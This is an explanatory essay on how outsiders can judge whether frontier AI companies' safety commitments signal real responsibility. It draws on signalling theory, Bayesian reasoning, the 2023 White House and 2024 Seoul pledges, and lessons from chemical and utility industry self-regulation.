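# Judging whether AI companies' safety commitments are credible signs of responsibility

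## Safety commitments and the questions they are meant to answer

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Between them they announce safety teams and research budgets, buy companies that test AI systems, and publish policies on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A safety commitment is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something in order to limit the risks of its AI. Governments gathered such commitments into joint declarations at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Since 2025, some governments have begun turning parts of them into law.

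Companies offer safety commitments as evidence that they understand and manage the risks of what they build. Outsiders find this hard to judge because the companies hold most of the facts that would confirm or refute it.

### What outsiders cannot see

A developer knows which tests it ran on a model and which it dropped, how well it guards the model against theft, and whether its own staff objected to the release, but customers, investors, governments and the public mostly do not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely includes exact test conditions, and that an outsider usually has no way to learn whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. Policymakers also have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks, and about how well the safeguards work, according to the *International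 AI Safety Report 2026*.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A full account of a model's safeguards would help people defeat them, and few people should have the details of how a model might assist with a biological weapon. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time, partly because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, where nobody can study them by testing the public product. An outsider therefore cannot infer from a company's silence that it is acting either responsibly or irresponsibly.

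*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may be because the team rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, and AI21 Labs, one of the best scorers, stopped disclosing how much computing power it used for training. Companies tend to publish the results of risk tests, but they seldom publish enough of the method for anyone else to repeat the test. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test material, which makes the results hard to interpret because a model may have already seen the questions.

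The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, all ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously bad score but have little reason to earn an especially good one.

Outsiders therefore rely on signals, which are observable acts or statements from which they infer things about the company that they cannot observe. Many of the signals in AI come from self-regulation, in which a company or an industry sets and enforces its own rules. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes voluntary commitments as the governance mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems. It also borrows a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which requires that outsiders can observe a company's conduct and that some competent body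 can demand a justification and impose consequences. Under pure self-regulation, the company decides how much anyone observes, and no outside body can demand a justification or impose consequences.

The usual remedy is assurance, in which someone other than the party making a claim examines it and states how confident they are that it is true. A financial audit is a familiar example. Brundage and colleagues distinguish two activities within assurance. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures the properties of a model or of the organisation that built it. This difference matters because a developer that claims very little can pass every verification and still run a dangerous operation.

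### Three questions about responsibility

"Is this company responsible?" is too coarse a question to answer from the evidence that companies provide. It contains at least three others:

1. Does the company understand the risks of its systems?
2. Does it manage those risks now?
3. Will it still manage them when doing so is expensive?

Suppose a developer publishes a thorough study of whether its new model could help a novice make a pathogen. The study is good evidence of understanding, since someone at the company evidently knows what the danger is and how to measure it. It is weaker evidence of management, because a company can run an excellent test and then ignore the result. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noticed this gap in the White House commitments of 2023. The companies promised to test their models, but they did not explain how the results would affect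 the decision to release, or even whether senior managers had to see the results first.

The study is also almost no evidence of what the company would have done in harder circumstances, such as if the result had been alarming, a competitor had just released a stronger model, and six months of extra work on safeguards would have lost the company a good part of its customers. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure that builds inside developers at such moments, including pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that the company can keep to its release date. The people who understand the risk may not be the people who decide on the release, and the two groups may have different things to lose.

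A company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety does not show that it understands the risks of its systems. A company that would gladly delay a release cannot do so over a danger it never thought to test for. Brundage and colleagues list developers' limited ability to anticipate the external risks of their own systems as a problem separate from their incentives.

### Inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes

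It helps to sort the evidence by how far it stands from the thing people care about, which is whether anyone gets hurt.

Inputs are the resources a company devotes to safety, such as staff, money, computing power and acquired companies. A promise to invest in protecting unreleased models from theft is a commitment about inputs. Inputs are easy to announce and fairly easy to count, but a company can spend its safety budget on work that does not improve safety.

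Processes are the rules and routines by which the company uses those resources. The main example is the safety framework, a published policy in which the company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework gives outsiders more direct evidence of the company's decisions than a headcount does, provided the company follows it.

Outputs are what the routines produce, such as a published test report, a repaired flaw or a delayed release. For example, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release, and according to Brundage and colleagues, the developers then addressed them. That is stronger evidence than the existence of a testing programme, because the testing led to changes. A long delay would be even stronger evidence of what a company does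 when safety is expensive.

Outcomes are the harms that occur or fail to occur. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. These counts are weak evidence of whether a company is responsible. Editors compile the database largely from journalism, so it leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases. A second monitor, which the OECD runs with automated searches in many languages, counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, so the total depends heavily on who is counting and how. Both totals also cover the whole field rather than individual companies, and AI use grew over the same period. Rare disasters pose a deeper problem, because a careless company can go for years without one, and by the time a disaster distinguishes it from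 a careful company, the information has come too late.

### What companies promised in Washington and Seoul

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple became the sixteenth in 2024. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises:

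1. to "red-team" models before release, which means having people attack them in search of dangerous behaviour, with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks;
2. to share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft by outsiders and insiders;
4. to reward third parties who find and report flaws;
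5. to develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. to publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new models, including the safety tests;
7. to give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Most of the eight commitments concern inputs or processes, though the published report is an output. None sets a target for outcomes, and the last is a promise to do good things with AI, which does not limit risk. The commitments set no danger level at which a company must stop, and they do not provide for anyone to check compliance. Promises about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. The wording leaves open whether the "current"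 frontier advances over time. If it does, a company that stays slightly behind the leaders could release one model after another without any of them being covered by these promises.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further on what a company would do if safety required it to give up a model. The British and South Korean governments hosted the summit, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* counted 16 initial signatories, including Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Others had joined by February 2025. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework was to include thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company had reduced it, and the steps the company would take on reaching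 one. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

That last promise is a pause commitment, and a large one on paper, but its value depends on the terms around it. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They may withhold commercially sensitive information if they judge that disclosing it would harm them out of proportion to the benefit to society. They promised only to explain how, "if at all", external parties take part in assessing the risks, so a company that involves nobody can comply by saying so. Companies have kept both sets of promises unevenly.

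In 2023 the White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Some of that regulation now exists in the European Union's AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A legal duty makes a promise easier to enforce but less informative about the company, because a developer that is legally required to publish a safety framework has not shown, by publishing one, that it would have done so voluntarily.

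### Who reads the signals

Buyers, insurers and investors need this evidence for different decisions. Businesses and public agencies choose which model to buy and which tasks to trust it with, and they may be accused of negligence if harm follows. Insurers decide whether to cover harm from AI, and some have excluded it altogether because of the uncertainty. Investors decide whether to invest and on what terms, and their optimism about AI has fluctuated. Just Capital (2026), a non-profit that studies corporate conduct, found that the share of investors who expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years rose from 80% in late 2025 to 94% in early 2026, then fell to 76% by the summer.

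Governments read these signals both as buyers and as lawmakers deciding whether voluntary commitments are enough. This gives companies a reason to make commitments that has little to do with safety, since a commitment that persuades a legislature to delay regulation may be very valuable to them. Ee and O'Brien left open whether the White House commitments would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

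Members of the public read the signals as users and voters, and in the United States most of them are unconvinced. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, is probably the best single source. It found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same figure as in 2024. Democrats and Republicans gave nearly identical answers in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats lacked confidence, compared with 53% of Republicans. Respondents had even less confidence in government regulation as an alternative, with 67% doubting that the government could regulate AI effectively.

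Americans answer more harshly when asked about the people in charge. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll from September 2026, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, below the federal government at 20% and far below independent experts at 43%. As a frontier developer, Anthropic has an obvious interest in the subject, but the result is unfavorable to companies like itself.

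The ranking does not hold in every survey. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), AI companies had a net score of minus 14 on trust to use AI responsibly, better than large technology companies and the federal government. The two surveys asked about different things, and a person can consistently think that a company uses AI well enough but should not decide how everyone else lives with it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked about businesses in general and found that 27% of Americans trust them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys of attitudes to AI as a whole and found that wording changed the numbers considerably but not their direction. Wording seems to affect measures of trust in the companies in the same way.

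These figures measure reputation. The respondents cannot see inside the companies any better than other outsiders, so their level of trust doesn't prove how careful the companies are. The polls are more useful for showing what kind of evidence people want. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Just Capital (2026) found in August that 55% of Americans said a pause in AI development would increase their trust in AI models, though the pause was hypothetical and people are not always good at predicting what would change their minds.

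## When a signal separates careful companies from careless ones

Outsiders can learn how careful a company is from something it does only if careful and careless developers differ in whether they would find it worth doing. If both would do it, seeing it done should not change anyone's mind, however expensive it was. The economist Michael Spence worked out the conditions under which a signal is informative in 1973, for the problem of an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them.

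### Spence's model

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined two groups of applicants, one whose work is worth 1 to the employer and one whose work is worth 2. Neither group learns anything useful for the job from education, but the less productive group finds it harder. Reaching level y takes y in money, time and effort for that group, and only y/2 for the more productive group. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a threshold y* and 1 to everyone else.

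A less productive applicant will skip the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, so the threshold y* must be above 1. A more productive applicant will get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly. At a threshold of 1.5, a less productive applicant gets 0.5 with the education and 1 without it, while a more productive one gets 1.25 with it and 1 without it.

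The same reasoning works for AI developers. Let B be what a company gains if outsiders believe it is careful, through contracts, recruits and perhaps lighter regulation. A signal separates the two types when:

cost to a careful company < B < cost to a careless company

Suppose B is $100 million and a safety measure costs a careful company $60 million and a careless one $150 million. The careful company comes out $40 million ahead by adopting the measure, while the careless one would lose $50 million and so does not adopt it. Outsiders can therefore tell the two apart.

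If B rises to $200 million and the costs stay the same, the careless company gains $50 million by adopting the measure and being believed, so it adopts the measure too. Economists call this pooling, and it means outsiders can't use the signal to tell the two companies apart. Being trusted is presumably worth far more to AI companies now than when they were small, so a signal that separated careful companies from careless ones in 2022 may not do so in 2026.

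Pooling can persist after everyone has noticed it. In one of Spence's variants, employers assume that anyone without the education is less productive, and they pay educated applicants the average. If the groups are equal in size, the average is 1.5. With a threshold of 0.4, a less productive applicant ends up with 1.1 by getting the education and 1 without it. Everyone therefore gets the education and employers learn nothing from it, but any applicant who skipped it would be worse off. A page of AI principles on a company's website probably works in a similar way. A company earns little trust by having one, but a large developer without one would attract questions.

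A signal can fail to separate careful companies from careless ones even if it costs the careless ones more. Spence points out that if education came only in lumps of one unit or three, employers could not use it to tell more productive workers from less productive ones. One unit would not put off the less productive group, and three would cost the more productive group more than it gained. AI developers may face a similar gap. A policy statement is too cheap to separate them, and a year without new models might ruin even a careful company. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, raises the same worry: companies can send cheap signals without changing much of what they do, but may be unable to send expensive ones and still compete successfully.

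Some safety work also pays for itself. Spence notes that if education raises productivity enough, everyone invests in it and it may stop working as a signal. Similarly, keeping a chatbot from insulting customers is good for business, so careless developers do it too.

In Spence's model, employers learn how productive each person is after hiring them, and correct their beliefs before the next round of hiring. Outsiders judging AI companies seldom find out whether a developer with an impressive safety programme was in fact careful, so they can go on misreading a signal for years.

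### Salaries and the power to stop a release

A safety researcher costs a careless company about as much as a careful one, so salaries do not create the difference in cost that the model requires. If a safety team costs $20 million a year and being believed is worth $100 million, both types of company will hire the team.

The team costs the two companies different amounts if it can stop releases. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each company plans ten releases a year and loses $30 million for each one the team blocks. The careful company has dealt with most problems before the team sees them, so the team blocks one of its releases, compared with five at the careless company. Including salaries, the team costs the careful company $50 million and the careless one $170 million, and B now lies between these two costs.

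A safety team's veto separates careful companies from careless ones only if the veto is real. A careless company can announce one and then overrule the team, keep it poorly informed or replace the people who use the veto, so that it pays only the team's salaries. Rosenstock calls this problem fakeability, meaning how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal stands for. Counting blocked releases does not settle whether a veto is real, because a strict team at a careful company and a powerless team at a careless one may both block almost nothing.

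### When cheap talk is informative

"Safety is our highest priority" is usually cheap talk, meaning that a developer loses nothing by saying it or by failing to act on it. Every developer has a reason to say it, because each gains if outsiders believe it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a message can carry some information even when the speaker gives up nothing to send it. How much it carries depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's. If their interests coincide, the speaker can reveal everything, and if they are directly opposed, the listener learns nothing, which lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare call "babbling". In between, the speaker can credibly convey a rough range but not an exact value.

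Suppose that a developer's safety score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that a regulator wants to treat the developer according to its true score. The developer wants to be treated as 10 points safer than it is. Reporting an exact score is useless, because every developer would add points to it. But the developer can credibly say whether it is above or below 30. If it says "below", the regulator assumes 15, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", the regulator assumes 65. A developer at exactly 30 wants to be treated as a 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by lying. A developer at 20 wants to be treated as a 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "below". If developers instead wanted to seem at least 25 points safer than they are, no message would be believable.

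A developer's statement deserves some weight, even without supporting evidence, when the developer and its audience would both lose if the audience believed something false. An example is a private warning to another company about a flaw in software they both use. Admissions against a company's own interest deserve weight too, though saying "our new model is dangerously capable" hurts a company less than it might seem to, because it also advertises the model.

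Most corporate statements carry at least a small risk for a company that lies. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A safety commitment's place on that continuum depends on how likely the company's staff, a court or an auditor would be to expose a false one, and on what would then happen to the company.

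### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how governments and companies could make their intentions about AI believable. It uses a list of four costs from research on international relations. Quek (2020) derived the list in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by asking whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards.

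| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the price? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | Now | No | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Continuing checks on AI systems, or accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
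| Reducible | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Investment in models that people can interpret |

CSET defines a costly signal as one that leaves the sender worse off if it backs down. Strictly, this definition fits tied hands better than sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. The distinction matters because the four costs are not equally good at deterring careless companies.

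A tied-hands commitment penalises a company only if it breaks its promise, which a careless company expects to do and a careful one does not. The penalty is often a damaged reputation. Spence deliberately left reputation out of his analysis, because most people look for jobs too rarely to build one as honest signallers. Frontier developers are few and return to the same customers and governments with every new model, so breaking a promise can damage their reputation. If nobody would notice or mind, however, the promise is cheap talk.

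Sunk costs are easier to see but often less informative. A testing laboratory costs about the same whoever builds it, so building one distinguishes careful companies from careless ones only if the careful ones gain more from being believed, and they may gain less. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government that secretly meant to do so would gain more from being believed than an honest one, because it would get time to carry out its plan. It would therefore pay any sunk cost that an honest government would. The parallel with companies is loose, but a careless developer that wins light regulation can take more advantage of it than a careful one would.

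A sender may stop paying installment costs. For example, a developer that promises to fund outside checks for ten years hasn't paid for any of them when it announces the promise. Quek concludes that an installment signal may need to be backed by a tied-hands penalty when senders can escape the later payments.

Reducible costs are probably the most useful of the four for judging companies. Tools that help explain a model's behavior are expensive to develop, but a company that uses them recovers some of the money by catching failures early. A company that builds them for show recovers much less, so it pays more overall for the same tools. Patell and Guest discuss a more direct version, in which the sender places assets in escrow and recovers them only by keeping its promise. They consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, although the sum at stake would have to outweigh the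 temptation to cheat.

Quek also tested how people respond to the four costs, in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. The signal's cost to the country was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale up to 10. A high cost of any kind made the threat more believable, but a low cost did so only if it was reducible. The experiments dealt with threats of war rather than promises of restraint, and they measured what people believed, not whether they were right. A costly gesture may impress an audience even if a careless sender would have made it too.

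### Anthropic's delay of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* discussed two AI companies that had gone beyond public statements. OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4 that described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similar product. The report treated Anthropic's lost revenue as an installment cost and concluded that the delay made its commitment to safety more credible.

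Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave a similar account on a podcast. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Amodei thought that "probably the world gained a few months". Claude came out in March 2023, and NDTV reported that Anthropic lost its lead in the market by waiting.

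If that account is right, the delay is a fairly good signal, since a company with no worries about a race had little reason to give up the lead. But other explanations also fit the delay. The product may not have been ready, or a small company may have lacked the computing power to serve millions of people. Anthropic may have preferred to let another company find out how the press and the courts would react to a chatbot. It may also have expected a reputation for restraint to attract researchers and investors who cared about safety. These explanations are conjectures and are compatible with Amodei's, but each could also have led a company that was not especially careful to delay, which weakens the delay as evidence.

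The strength of Anthropic's 2022 decision as a signal also depends on how much it expected to lose by holding back its model, which was probably much less than it eventually lost. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, and before it nobody knew how much a chatbot might earn. Anthropic could also end the delay at any time by releasing the model, as it did once a competitor had moved. The episode is therefore evidence that Anthropic would give up being first, but much weaker evidence that it would hold back a model while its competitors sold theirs. Its decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, which the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes, came in a far more crowded market.

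The comparison caused trouble at OpenAI, because Toner sat on its board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her over the report and said that it put the company at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation, according to an email that the New York Times saw and Futurism summarised. Toner defended the report as academic work. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a New Yorker source who said that Altman then set directors against one another to try to force her off the board. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Large numbers of staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner resigned.

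The directors had other reasons for distrust, so the report did not cause all of this. For example, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee run jointly by OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the reporter Keach Hagey. In an interview covered by Fortune (2024), Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. Robison (2023) reported that, after leaving the board, Toner denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

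Altman argued in his email that any criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. In signalling terms he was right, because directors normally have good reasons to praise their own company. A director's remark that a competitor behaved better is therefore more informative than the same remark from a stranger.

### How far a signal should move a belief

Real signals rarely separate careful companies from careless ones perfectly. Most are only somewhat more common among careful companies. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much each signal should change an outsider's mind. The figures that follow are invented.

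Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 developers are careful. Before looking at any evidence, an outsider should put the chance that a given developer is careful at 30%. Now suppose that 95% of the careful developers and 80% of the careless ones have a safety team. That makes 285 careful developers with a team and 560 careless ones, so the chance that a developer with a team is careful is 285 out of 845, or about 34%.

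Suppose next that 60% of careful developers would accept an independent audit, but only 10% of careless ones would. Then 180 careful developers and 70 careless ones accept. Learning that a developer has accepted an audit therefore raises the chance that it is careful from 30% to 72% (180 out of 250).

A signal's strength depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the signal is from a careful company than from a careless one. The ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2, for the team and 60/10, or 6, for the audit. An outsider can multiply the starting odds by this ratio to get the updated odds. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying by the audit's ratio of 6 gives 18 to 7, which is 72% again.

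The absence of a signal is also evidence, and sometimes stronger evidence than its presence. In this example, 15 careful developers and 140 careless ones have no safety team, so lacking a team lowers the chance that a developer is careful from 30% to about 10%. Having a team raises that chance only slightly. Refusing the audit lowers it from 30% to 16%, a smaller drop because many careful developers refuse too.

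Multiplying the likelihood ratios of a company's signals works only if the signals are independent among careful companies and also among careless ones. Suppose that a developer publishes a safety framework, joins an industry safety body and signs a government pledge, and that 80% of careful companies and 40% of careless ones do each of these. Each signal has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the signals were independent in both groups, their combined ratio would be 8, which would raise a 30% chance that the developer is careful to about 77%.

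But one public affairs department may have arranged all three for a single reason, such as an approaching vote on regulation. If every company that does one of them does them all, the second and third add no information, and the chance that the company is careful stays at about 46%. Real cases usually fall somewhere in between, so each new signal should be judged by how likely careful and careless companies are to send it once they have sent the earlier ones. If 95% of careful companies with a framework also sign the pledge, and so do 90% of careless companies with a framework, the pledge raises the chance only from about 46% to 47.5%. The promises in Washington and Seoul overlap in this way because several companies made both, and the Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks.

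These percentages are judgements, because no one has a list of developers known to be careful or careless from which to estimate them. Reasonable people may disagree widely about them. The method is still useful because it makes an outsider ask how often a careless company would have done the same thing.

### Sincere promises that fail

Costly signals are mainly evidence of intentions, as CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* presents them. They do not distinguish a well-meaning developer that understands a danger from one that misunderstands it, because both will send the same signals for the same reasons. Similarly, Spence observed that a qualification can be a signal for one kind of job but not for another.

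A company may also make a promise sincerely and later no longer want to keep it. Patell and Guest describe two versions of this problem for states. In a "power shift", the sender's position changes so much that the losses that once restrained it become small compared with what it could gain. In a "type shift", the sender's aims change, because new people take over or the same people come to want different things.

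Suppose that breaking a pause commitment would cost a developer $500 million in lost contracts and reputation, while keeping it would cost $100 million in delayed sales. Even a developer that cares only about money will keep the promise. Three years later the market has grown, and the same delay would cost $5 billion. Unless the penalty has grown as well, that developer will now break its promise. A developer whose executives care about safety for its own sake may hold out longer, but its investors will press it to give way, and the executives may persuade themselves that the original threshold was too strict. Either developer could break its promise without anyone having lied.

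A company's type, careful or careless, can change faster than a state's. Of the four OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman in November 2023, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the new board, so anyone who had trusted OpenAI because of its board had to reassess the company within weeks.

A promise is most secure when the sender can no longer break it. Patell and Guest call such arrangements foreclosure guarantees, and they acknowledge the difficulties, above all that others must be able to verify that the forbidden option is gone. A company could come close by giving an outside body the legal power to block its releases. Without such an arrangement, a promise is evidence about the people who made it and what they stood to lose at the time, so outsiders should reassess it if the leadership changes or the company comes to have much more to gain by breaking it.

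## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

Chemical makers, power companies and nuclear plant operators promised to police themselves decades before AI developers did, and researchers have compared some of those promises with what the companies later did. Promises that nobody outside the industry checked or enforced mostly changed little. Some programmes with outside inspectors did better, and the most admired one was backed by a regulator that could shut down a plant.

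### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt.

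The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required companies to keep reducing their waste without saying by how much. A company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and nobody else had to verify it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade later it had not expelled any.

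In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used a public register in which US factories report their toxic emissions, and followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members at any one time. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

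Firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, which sped up after 1990 while members continued at about their old pace. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so many members could truthfully have advertised large reductions. Similarly, if an AI developer's models become safer after it signs a pledge, the pledge may have had nothing to do with it unless those models improve faster than the models of developers that did not sign.

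The evidence that Responsible Care failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it made members worse. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, although that test relies mostly on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study covers only toxic emissions, whereas the codes also dealt with emergency planning, transport and worker safety.

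### Why poor performers join

Large and well-known chemical companies joined because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Heavy polluters had a different reason, since membership could act as what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", making companies look alike to outsiders and giving them something to point to after an accident. Economists use the term adverse selection for cases like this, where a programme attracts the participants its organisers least want.

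Adverse selection can make joining a programme evidence that a company is careless. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of careful companies and 30% of careless ones join. The likelihood ratio is then 20/30, or about 0.67, so an outsider who initially gave a company a 30% chance of being careful should lower that estimate to about 22% after learning that it has joined.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats adverse selection as one of three persistent problems for self-regulation programmes. The others are moral hazard, where members join and then do less than they should, and free riding, where companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared trade-association programmes to see whether adverse selection was specific to the chemical industry. They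 concluded that programmes were less prone to it if they had explicit sanctions, such as expelling members that did not comply. But they compared only four programmes, which differed in many ways besides their penalties.

Nash also noticed that trade associations write environmental codes mainly in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves. A code may therefore be better evidence of an industry's reputation than of its conduct.

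The chemical industry later changed Responsible Care. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme verified by third parties, according to the industry's reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an account of King's work, cites a federal government report that partly credited his research with Lenox for the programme's improvement. The 1990s results are therefore evidence about a programme without outside checks and should not count against the later version.

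### Decoupling and the late joiners

A company can fail to follow its own policies without intending to deceive anyone. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal policies because regulators, customers and other organisations expect them to. Following those policies closely may get in the way of daily work, so organisations let what they do day to day differ from their formal policies. This gap is called decoupling. An AI developer might, for example, create a release review board because governments expect one, but hold its meetings after the marketing department has fixed the release date.

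Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, looked for decoupling in Climate Challenge, a programme that American power companies and the US Department of Energy ran from 1995 to 2000. Each company chose its own commitment to limit greenhouse gases and reported on it every year. Companies faced no penalty for missing their targets and could leave at any time.

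The study covered 132 large utilities. Of these, 62 signed at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 signed later, and 49 never joined. As a group, the participants did not cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than the non-participants. The early joiners did, but the late joiners did no better than the non-participants.

The size of the early joiners' advantage is doubtful, though its direction is more believable. Delmas and Montes-Sancho's estimate implies that an average utility that joined early would have cut its emissions per unit of electricity by about 70% between 1996 and 2000. That is hard to believe of companies that generated more than three-quarters of their power from fossil fuels. Early joiners also made up three-quarters of the participants, so an effect that large should have shown up in the programme's overall result, but it did not.

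The two groups had different reasons to join. Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they had already spent more on pollution controls. Late joiners had spent even less than companies that never joined. Late joiners were under less political pressure, but staying out could be embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly because the company had not signed up. By October 1996 the government was announcing that participants had pledged almost half of the cuts the United States had promised in 1992, so a late joiner could expect credit for a success that didn't depend on it.

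The companies that were making real cuts had little reason to expose the ones that weren't. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that early joiners tolerated these symbolic members because the programme needed enough members to survive. A careful AI developer may similarly keep quiet about a careless company that has signed the same pledge, so outsiders should not take the careful developer's silence as an endorsement.

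The date an AI company signed a safety commitment is at best a rough guide to how responsible it is. Some companies signed the White House and Seoul commitments months after the first group, when signing had become normal and attracted less scrutiny. But a young company may sign late only because it was too small to be invited earlier. A company's safety practices before it signed are better evidence than the date.

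### Promises that keep a law away

The sponsors of Climate Challenge were open about its political purpose. The Clinton administration had been considering a system of tradable emission limits, and the Department of Energy's website said "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Germany made a similar bargain in 1995. Its main industry associations agreed to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from 1990 levels within ten years, and the government indicated that it would not bring in an energy tax.

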